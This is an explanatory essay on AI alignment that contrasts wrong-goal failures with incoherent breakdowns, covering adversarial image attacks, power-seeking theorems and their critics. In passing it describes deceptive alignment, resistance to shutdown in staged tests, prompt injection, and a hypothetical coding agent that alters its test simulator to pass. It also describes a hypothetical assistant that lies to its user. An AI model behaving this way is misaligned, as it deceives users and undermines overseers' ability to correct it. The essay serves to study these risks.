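# Competent Pursuit of Wrong Goals versus Incoherent Failure on Adversarial Inputs

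## Failing by wrong goal and failing by breakdown

AI systems that learn from data sometimes fail in situations their training did not cover. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get such systems to do what their designers intend, sort these failures into two types. In a wrong-goal failure, or goal misgeneralization, the system keeps its skills but uses them for something nobody intended. In a breakdown, or capability misgeneralization, the system loses the skill the new situation calls for, and its actions serve no evident goal.

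Many researchers regard wrong goals as the greater danger, since a system that has stopped working can't pursue anything for long. The distinction between pursuing a wrong goal and breaking down seems clear in theory, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that a user has talked out of its safety rules, a Go program that loses to a simple trick, or an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page.

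### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights, which are set by training. The model produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it slightly. This cycle repeats, over billions or trillions of examples for the systems that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and a grader (a program, a person or another model) returns a score called the reward. The algorithm then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

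Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) write the policy as π(a | s), where s is the situation and a is the action. For example, a game-playing program's policy turns screens into moves, and a chatbot's policy turns the text so far into more text.

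Training tests a policy only on the situations that come up. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that two settings of the weights can therefore both score well in training and still behave differently elsewhere. Its smallest example has no neural network. An assistant that books flights for a user, Alice, learns by searching for three numbers that reproduce her past choices: the values she puts on a higher price, a stop and flying at night. Her true values are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In both recorded choices, she took a non-stop night flight over two flights with a stop.

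The values 1, −5 and 2 reproduce those choices just as well. Alice's first flight cost 7 units, so its score is −7 − 3 = −10 under her true values, against −12 and −13 for the alternatives. Under the wrong values its score is 7 + 2 = 9, against 1 and 3, so the same flight ranks first. But an assistant with the wrong values prefers high prices and night departures. Given a choice between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, it books the expensive one.

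Training also leaves the behavior of large systems partly undetermined. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained production-grade models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. The models scored about the same on ordinary test data, but their scores differed more on stress tests, which probe particular kinds of unfamiliar input.

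Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge badly in some other situation. They prove that a training method with no bias toward any particular one of several equally capable systems may then produce one that serves the wrong goal, even if all the feedback was correct. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, and real training methods do have biases, because the design of the network and the algorithm make some solutions much more likely than others.

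Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now encounters. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a detector trained on photographs of cows in grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Designers cannot train on every situation, because many features of the world stay constant during training without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a major war and the price of clean water as examples of such features.

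Good performance under one kind of shift is also weak evidence of good performance under another. Wibowo and colleagues list five parts of a reinforcement-learning task that can change, including where an episode starts, what the system observes and what its actions lead to. No single method did best under every change across the benchmarks and experiments they examined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

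### The two failures

A delivery driver might learn the job over a summer when every parcel happens to be for the last house in the street. When the parcels carry other addresses in autumn, the driver still steers well, finds a way round roadworks and arrives on time, but leaves everything at the last house. A colleague might know that parcels go to the address on the label but have driven only in clear weather. In fog, the colleague brakes at random, misses turnings and ends up on the verge.

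The driver at the last house has a wrong-goal failure, and the driver in the fog has broken down. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy with the wrong goal as one that "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". The intended goal is what the designers wanted the system to pursue (deliver to the address on the label). The behavioural goal is the one that best explains what the system does (deliver to the last house).

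Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. A driver who cannot read labels lacks a skill. They provisionally define a system as capable if a better instruction, or a little extra training compared with learning the task from scratch, would be enough for it to do the task.

They also use "goal misgeneralization" only for cases in which the training feedback was correct. If the firm had paid its drivers for every parcel left on any doorstep, the misdeliveries would instead come from a faulty reward. "Wrong-goal failure" is a broader term that applies wherever the goal came from.

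The two failures need different fixes. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. Better prediction should reduce breakdowns. But if the scoring is skewed, better prediction can make matters worse, because the system gets better at planning for the wrong outcome.

A low score does not show whether a model pursued the wrong goal or broke down. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, gave a small language model the same multiple-choice questions under two labels, A and B. They first trained it to imitate two characters in equal measure, one who answers under A and refuses under B, and one who does the reverse. Then they rewarded correct answers under A only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under A and fell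 from 40% to zero under B. Because the questions were identical, the model had not lost the knowledge, though anyone who saw only the zero would have diagnosed a loss of skill. The reward had selected the character who refuses under B. The set-up is deliberately artificial, and whether "refuse under B" counts as a goal is debatable.

### Ascribing a goal from behaviour

Shah and colleagues count a neural network's behaviour in a given setting as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The network does not need to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating a thing as if it had aims when doing so predicts what it will do.

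On its own, the definition is too broad, because the driver on the verge perfectly achieves the goal "stay on the verge". Shah and colleagues therefore accept an example only if the system also scores close to the best possible on some non-trivial task.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formalize the same idea in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare two explanations of a record τ of what the system did. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that record if an agent was pursuing some reward, averaged over many candidate rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if a "device", a fixed rule with no aim, produced it, averaged over many candidate devices. They diagnose a wrong goal when the system earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

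The verdict depends on which rewards and devices the evaluator considered plausible beforehand. Langosco and colleagues carried out the full calculation only in a small grid world. For their video-game agents, they hypothesised a goal and checked that it fitted the behaviour. They granted that other goals might fit too, as is usually the case when a goal is inferred from behaviour.

Unlike the driver on the verge, the driver at the last house behaves coherently, meaning that many actions work together toward one outcome and adapt to obstacles. Behaviour can be repeatable without being coherent, as when a program freezes in the same corner on every run and makes no progress.

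Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned its job before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks it to arrange a video call instead. The assistant reminds her how much she has missed the restaurant's curry. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. It responds to each objection with another attempt to get her to the restaurant.

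A narrower kind of coherence can be measured. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze. Most of the agents were trained on one shape and later on another. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects, a choice these agents had never faced, and tested whether each agent's choices fitted a single scale. On such a scale, every object has a score, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores.

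Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, so leaving the training situations does not always make behaviour erratic. However, a stable preference among coloured shapes falls far short of the ability to overcome a series of obstacles.

### Inputs that someone searched for

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen, usually by search, to make a system fail, so naturally occurring fog doesn't count. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", stresses in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the defining feature is the attacker's intention to cause a mistake. The change to the input need not be small or invisible, and the attempt can fail, which is why attacks have success rates.

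To attack an image model, the attacker commonly starts with an ordinary image x and looks for the change η that makes the model's error as large as possible while altering no pixel value by more than a small amount ε, in the notation of *A Research Agenda* (2019). *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces the standard example, in which a classifier labels a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

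Adversarial inputs are a kind of distribution shift, since they come from a different source than the training data. They differ from ordinary shift because an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make the model fail. Once the attacker finds a weakness, they can use it to cause failures as often as they like, even if ordinary use would hardly ever expose it.

However, the attacker's search explains how an input was found but little about the flaw it exploits. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) present theoretical and experimental evidence that image classifiers' errors on adversarial images and on randomly corrupted ones have the same underlying source. On this account, the attacker finds weaknesses that the classifier already had.

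### Cause and form

The cause of a failure doesn't determine its form. Attacks and new situations can each lead to either breakdown or coherent pursuit of a wrong goal, although the best-known examples pair attacks with breakdown and new situations with wrong goals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, defines an "integrity violation" as an attack that makes a system's outputs serve the attacker's objective. An AI agent can serve that objective with all its skills intact, as happens in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them instead of its user's.

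| Cause | Incoherent: no evident goal | Coherent: skill serves an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
| New situation, no attacker | An agent in a 3D game gets stuck near the top of the map after Shah and colleagues turn its view upside down | An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a coin runs past it to the end of the level |
| Input chosen by an attacker | A classifier labels a slightly altered panda a gibbon | An agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and carries them out for the attacker |

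Researchers chose the upside-down view, but it belongs in the top row because they did not search for the most harmful view. The panda fits its cell less well because a single label is not a sequence of actions, so the idea of coherence barely applies. Langosco and colleagues concede that skill and goal are hard to separate in such systems. Shah and colleagues are willing to treat some classifier errors as wrong goals, such as detecting snow when the designers meant the classifier to detect wolves.

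### Three questions for every case

Since the table sorts by cause and form alone, it helps to ask three things of any particular failure.

A system can fail because of a fault in its skill, its beliefs or its goal. The two standard categories, wrong goal and breakdown, don't describe failures of belief well. For example, a driver with an out-of-date map may set off for the right address, drive faultlessly and arrive at a building site. The driver has the skill and the intended goal, but out-of-date beliefs.

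A long, coherent series of actions that gets around obstacles is much better evidence of a goal than a single wrong label or forbidden answer. Any sustained pursuit of power would also require this kind of behaviour.

A system's behaviour may serve no goal at all, a goal the system picked up in training, or somebody else's goal. That other person could be the author of a hidden instruction, or a user who writes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. An attacker can redirect a system even when it does what it was trained to do, just as a thief who swaps the label on a parcel can get a well-trained driver to deliver it to the thief's door.

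## Why wrong goals are said to be the greater danger

The idea that wrong goals are worse than breakdowns is older than the term "goal misgeneralization". In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how developers could ensure that a powerful system never fails catastrophically, even on inputs unlike its training data. He doubted that anyone could rule out every failure, or needed to. He called breakdowns "benign" failures and wrong-goal failures "malign" ones. He argued that malign failures systematically work against human values and would threaten humanity even without any other destructive technology.

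He also thought researchers could find malign failures more easily than erratic ones by looking inside a network. Training makes a network intelligent only in the parts the training examples exercise. A malign failure draws on that intelligence, so the parts behind it should also be active on ordinary training data, where researchers can look for them. An erratic response to a strange input might come from parts that never did anything useful.

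In 2019 Vladimir Mikulik split robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working outside its training, into two axes, one for the system's capabilities and one for its alignment with what the designers wanted. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, and more of it seems better. Under Mikulik's division, robust capabilities are good only if alignment is robust too. He suggested that for some systems, designers might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. He conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes.

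Langosco and colleagues took up the claim in 2022, with a hedge. Goal misgeneralization "might be more dangerous", they wrote, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas a breakdown risks only accidents due to incompetence. Ngo and colleagues added an account of how a wrong goal could lead a very capable system to seek power. Assembled from these texts and the discussion around them, the argument has four premises:

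1. Competence multiplies harm, because a skilled system can bring about outcomes that a broken one would almost never reach.
2. A wrong goal pushes in one direction, so its effects add up, while the effects of erratic behaviour partly cancel out.
3. A capable system with a wrong goal may resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching the goal.
4. As systems grow more capable, breakdowns become rarer and wrong goals do more damage.

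The premise about direction rests partly on arithmetic. Someone who takes 100 one-metre steps, each in a random direction, typically ends up about 10 metres from the start, while someone who takes them all in one direction ends up 100 metres away. But the comparison assumes that no single step is disastrous, and a step near a cliff can be.

### Optimizing an incomplete goal

The phrase "arbitrarily bad" refers to a theorem about incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of those features. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one feature to get more of another.

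One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy it optimizes. As the system optimizes the proxy, the true value rises, levels off and then falls. The true value eventually falls whichever two features the designers include.

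This example with two goods and invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Let A be the time people spend watching and B their well-being, and let the true value of an outcome be A + B. Suppose A²/10 + B can be at most 10, so each extra unit of watching reduces well-being by more than the one before. The designers tell the system to increase A but leave B out of its goal.

| Watching (A), the proxy | Well-being (B) | True value (A + B) |
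|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

Increasing A raises the true value until A = 5. After that, each step reduces well-being by more than it increases watching, but the proxy keeps rising and doesn't reflect the loss. How far the true value falls depends on how low well-being can go. If well-being can't drop below zero, the system stops at A = 10 and people are no worse off than at the start. If it can drop to −80, the true value ends at −50.

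Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one good that the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough. The theorem applies to whatever goal the system actually optimizes, whether the designers wrote it down or the system picked it up in training. It does not establish that omitted goods can fall that low in the real world.

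The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people can revise it at regular intervals and the robot doesn't waste resources, each revision can bring a further gain. In the example, a designer who checked at A = 5 could stop the system or tell it to count well-being. But the robot must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and the remedy fails if a capable system interferes with their ability to revise its objective.

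*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares competent and incompetent systems. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to get it. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between those two.

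Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable agent, rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests, might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that its code still passes.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, to keep such an agent above the threshold, its reward must carry at least D/p bits of information about what the designers want. D measures the gap between the threshold and the result of optimizing an arbitrary reward. For each possible outcome, they average a capable agent's best chance of bringing it about across possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages. An outcome is the whole history of what the agent will observe, so any particular one is very unlikely to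 be attainable. If p is one in a million, the reward must carry at least a million times D bits.

The proof treats the value of each outcome, or each cluster of similar outcomes, as independent of all the others. An agent that learns one kind of outcome is bad therefore learns nothing about any other kind, which is a harsh assumption for modern systems because they generalize widely. Marklund and colleagues also note that most known cases of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, have been benign. And they prove that a very small amount of information can be enough for an agent to beat the untrained baseline if its capabilities are suitably limited. So pursuing a flawed goal competently can help up to a point before it does harm, as in the table.

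### What sustained power-seeking requires

Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or freedom from correction because these help with many goals. A system that does it for long needs:

- an aim that persists from one step to the next
- the ability to plan, choosing actions now for what they make possible later
- a usable model of the world, including the people who oversee the system
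- an outcome for which power is useful

Ngo and colleagues describe similar conditions. In their terms, a system plans towards "internally-represented goals" if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. It has "situational awareness" if it can use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. The researchers worry most about "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unprecedented situations. A robot with the narrower goal of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off only until it delivers the coffee.

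A system that has broken down usually lacks a plan or a usable model of its surroundings. It may do damage, but it is unlikely to gain the means to do more. Many systems that competently pursue wrong goals also don't meet the conditions for the greater danger. For example, the game agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level keeps its skills, but power would be no use to it in its small world.

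A system that met all four conditions might be hard to correct through training. Ngo and colleagues argue that it would behave well for the time being, because high reward makes people more likely to trust and deploy it and makes the training algorithm less likely to alter its goals. They call this deceptive alignment, and rewarding such behaviour could reinforce the wrong goal that produced it. This was largely a forecast in 2022. Some language models have since resisted shutdown in staged tests.

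### Why power might serve most goals

The thesis of instrumental convergence is that power, or something close to it, helps with almost any goal. If this is right, designers can't keep power from being useful to an agent just by avoiding a few unusual goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the thesis mainly to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, whose examples of things that help with almost any goal include survival, resources, information and the preservation of one's own goals. For example, an agent whose current goal is to make paperclips has a reason to prevent anyone from reprogramming it to minimize them, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

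Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and a reward one step later counts for less by a factor γ. They define the agent's power in state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from s onward, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is an average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore the agent's average ability to achieve many different goals.

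Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

The main theorems rely on swapping rewards between states, not on rewards being random. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could settle in by staying on makes staying on the best choice. Every assignment that favours shutdown has a partner like this, so staying on is at least as good as shutdown in at least half of the possible rearrangements of the same rewards. When the agent has more states to settle in, the share of rearrangements that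 favour staying on can be larger.

Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. Death leads to a single frozen "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other end states within reach. For most reward functions, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore avoids immediate death. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

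Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that they count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner later extended the work, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), to a wide range of decision-makers that need not be optimal but are "retargetable", meaning that changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. The extended result still concerns most parameter settings, and developers do not pick settings at random, so it may not hold for the ones they choose.

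### What the theorem leaves unproved

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the instrumental convergence argument conflates three claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An artificial agent might likewise have several goals that restrain one another. Turner and colleagues' theorems mainly concern the first claim, but the case for catastrophe needs the third.

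Thorstad also objects to counting states. In one thought experiment, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. Dreamland contains more states than the rest of the environment, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and staying. If real agents would behave that way, adding Dreamland would be an easy fix. If a sensible agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

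Dreamland seriously weakens the counting argument but does much less to weaken the informal point about coffee. An agent whose goal is to deliver coffee gains nothing in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains, and still has to keep running until it has made the delivery. The agent's behavior depends on its goal, but the theorem was supposed to let us predict behavior without knowing the goal.

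The earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) also raises an objection about "wise fools". The theorems model agents using simple forms of reinforcement learning, but the wider argument assumes those agents are clever enough to overpower humanity. Thorstad argues that an agent that clever could probably also represent the reasons against doing so. The objection is weaker if an agent can understand a reason without acting on it, and Thorstad accepts that motivation needs separate treatment.

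Others dispute which goals are convergent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that rationality biases agents with randomly selected desires towards leaving less to chance and preserving their desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but that disempowering humans might close options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, which weakens a standard reason for expecting agents to resist correction.

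Tarsney defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis by showing that, for agents that maximize expected utility, power is a convergent goal under several definitions. But he proves that power cannot rank every pair of options, because one option may be better for some goals and the other for different goals. In such cases, an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict its choice. The prediction becomes more reliable when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because control over almost every outcome is useful whichever outcome the agent prefers. The thesis therefore predicts less about everyday choices than about situations where an agent could gain such power, which would be reckless to create as an experiment.

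### Whether scale makes wrong goals worse

In many skills, breakdowns will plausibly fade as systems improve, since more training and larger models have made AI systems more competent. It is less clear whether wrong goals will do more damage. Ngo and colleagues argue that a better understanding of what people want would not by itself give a system the right goal, because training selects for high scores and some wrong goals score well.

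They also consider a system that has learned to be honest and to make money. If its notion of honesty differs slightly from ours, some ways of making money will count as honest by its standard but dishonest by ours. A more capable system can think of more ways to make money, so it is more likely to find these.

Thorstad argues the opposite, that misgeneralization becomes narrower and less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a broader range of situations, much as it does in humans. Many of the published examples involve very simple agents, and in his view none comes close to the degree of misgeneralization that a catastrophe would require. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research. It refused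 and gave moral reasons.

One conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, but the argument from broader training is serious. If Thorstad is right, wrong goals may become rarer, but the remaining ones may do more harm because more capable systems pursue them. Researchers have also begun to measure whether larger models' errors are more consistent or more random.

### Where malign and benign failures meet

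Christiano thought benign failures could also be dangerous. Erratic behaviour may help an outside attacker, much as a security hole does, and where the stakes are already high, a benign failure could threaten humanity's survival, just as human incompetence could. He still thought such failures were different in kind from the pursuit of wrong goals, because they create opportunities for destructive conflict without consistently favouring one set of goals over human values.

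He also described a case in which the distinction does not hold. Suppose a system learns to predict what a person prefers, then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies its own prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error, much as an attacker searches for inputs that exploit errors in an image classifier. The original flaw is a lack of skill at predicting preferences, but the system ends up working competently against the person.

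*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example of how a small error in the reward can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. The agent can reach a valuable end, worth M, by passing through a state that is useful only as a means. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives the means a reward of M/20. After reaching the end, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, so its average reward from pursuing the end is low. If M and the delay are large enough, the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the means forever.

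Christiano hoped that designers could sharpen the distinction by aiming for "corrigible" systems, which accept correction, rather than systems that try to act optimally on a person's predicted preferences. He called this hope highly speculative.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a genuine option to go rogue successfully, for example by escaping human control. An AI with a wrong goal might misbehave only on these inputs and behave well on all others. So an AI that fails only on particular inputs isn't necessarily breaking down, and its good behaviour elsewhere doesn't rule out a wrong goal.

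Developers can't test how an AI responds to a real chance of taking control without giving it that chance, and they may not be able to recover if the AI takes control. They have to rely on what they learn from safe inputs, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them even if the friend has never had the opportunity, and an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.

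But developers still struggle to get reliably good behaviour on safe inputs, as jailbreaks show. Carlsmith cautions that an AI which lies or cheats on its tasks would not necessarily try to take over the world, given the chance. And unless developers restrict what an AI can do as its capabilities grow, it will have workable ways to go rogue in more situations, so developers will have fewer inputs on which they can safely test it.

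## Image classifiers fooled by small changes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each of its labels. A classifier that labels an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon may be competently applying a different concept from the one its designers intended. Experiments done after the panda example suggest this interpretation, though the example is usually cited as a breakdown under attack.

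### How tiny changes add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label a series of photographs "ostrich", though people could hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals.

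Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes chosen to fool a classifier. One classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when noise had made them barely readable to people. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues found by searching were about a sixteenth the size of that noise, yet the targeted classifiers got none of the altered digits right. Some of these digits also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely separate pictures, so the weakness wasn't limited to one network.

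The search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and J the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the error grows as each pixel value rises. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the error. Because the attacker uses only the gradient's sign, every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

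A linear model with invented numbers shows why such small steps matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It adds up the results and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. One photograph scores +4. The attacker subtracts 0.01 from every pixel value with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to every one with a negative weight. Each change takes only 0.001 off the total, but together they take off 10, and the score falls to −6.

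If the attacker had moved each pixel value in a random direction, the changes would mostly have cancelled out and shifted the score by about 0.1. In general, the attack moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The attacker can therefore move the score further on a larger picture without making the change to any one pixel more visible.

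The method also worked on real networks. With a larger ε of 0.25, which leaves handwritten digits easy for people to read, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared such classifiers, which work on natural pictures, to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it.

They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation has not held up well for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption, that a network responds linearly in the region around a picture and its altered copy. The picture and its copy lay in different linear regions, and the network's response changed slope more often along the direction of the attack than along a random one. The sum above is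 exact for a linear model but only roughly explains why the attack works on a deep network.

### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the fooled classifier is responding to real information. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from the picture x, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if E[y · f(x)] is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the correct label. It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to the picture. Some features could be useful without being robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint pattern that no person would notice.

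To find out whether such patterns exist, they built a training set that looks wrongly labelled from beginning to end:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Take a training picture, say of a dog, choose a target class, say "cat", and alter the picture slightly until the classifier answers "cat".
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
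4. Do the same for the rest of the pictures, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The second classifier did far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing from them about real cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
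|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed labels is the harder test because every dog in it is labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the invisible patterns that the alterations added, and real cats must have those patterns too.

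Ilyas and his co-authors also ran the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network relied on. A classifier trained on those pictures in the ordinary way was also fairly resistant to attack.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that classifiers rely on predictive patterns people cannot see, and that standard attacks work by changing those patterns. This would also explain why one altered picture can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures would pick up similar patterns.

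On this reading, the classifier that labels the panda a gibbon is competently detecting the wrong concept. The designers wanted it to detect what a person would call a gibbon, but it learned to detect whatever features went with the label "gibbon" in the training pictures, and the attacker did add some of those features to the picture of the panda. The two concepts give the same labels on ordinary photographs, just as the flight-booking assistant's wrong values matched Alice's past choices.

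### Replies from other researchers

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each rebuilt the experiment with mislabelled pictures and got the same effect.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the alterations had also added faint traces of visible features. He trained a simple model that could use only robust features. Trained on the set with random labels, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so visible features explain some of the earlier result from that set. Trained on the set with fixed labels, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for invisible patterns.

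*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attacker can also fool a classifier without using such patterns. Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten similar ones. His attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. He then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. A classifier trained on his altered pictures learned nothing about the real classes from his changes. It got 2.5% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on pictures from the standard attack.

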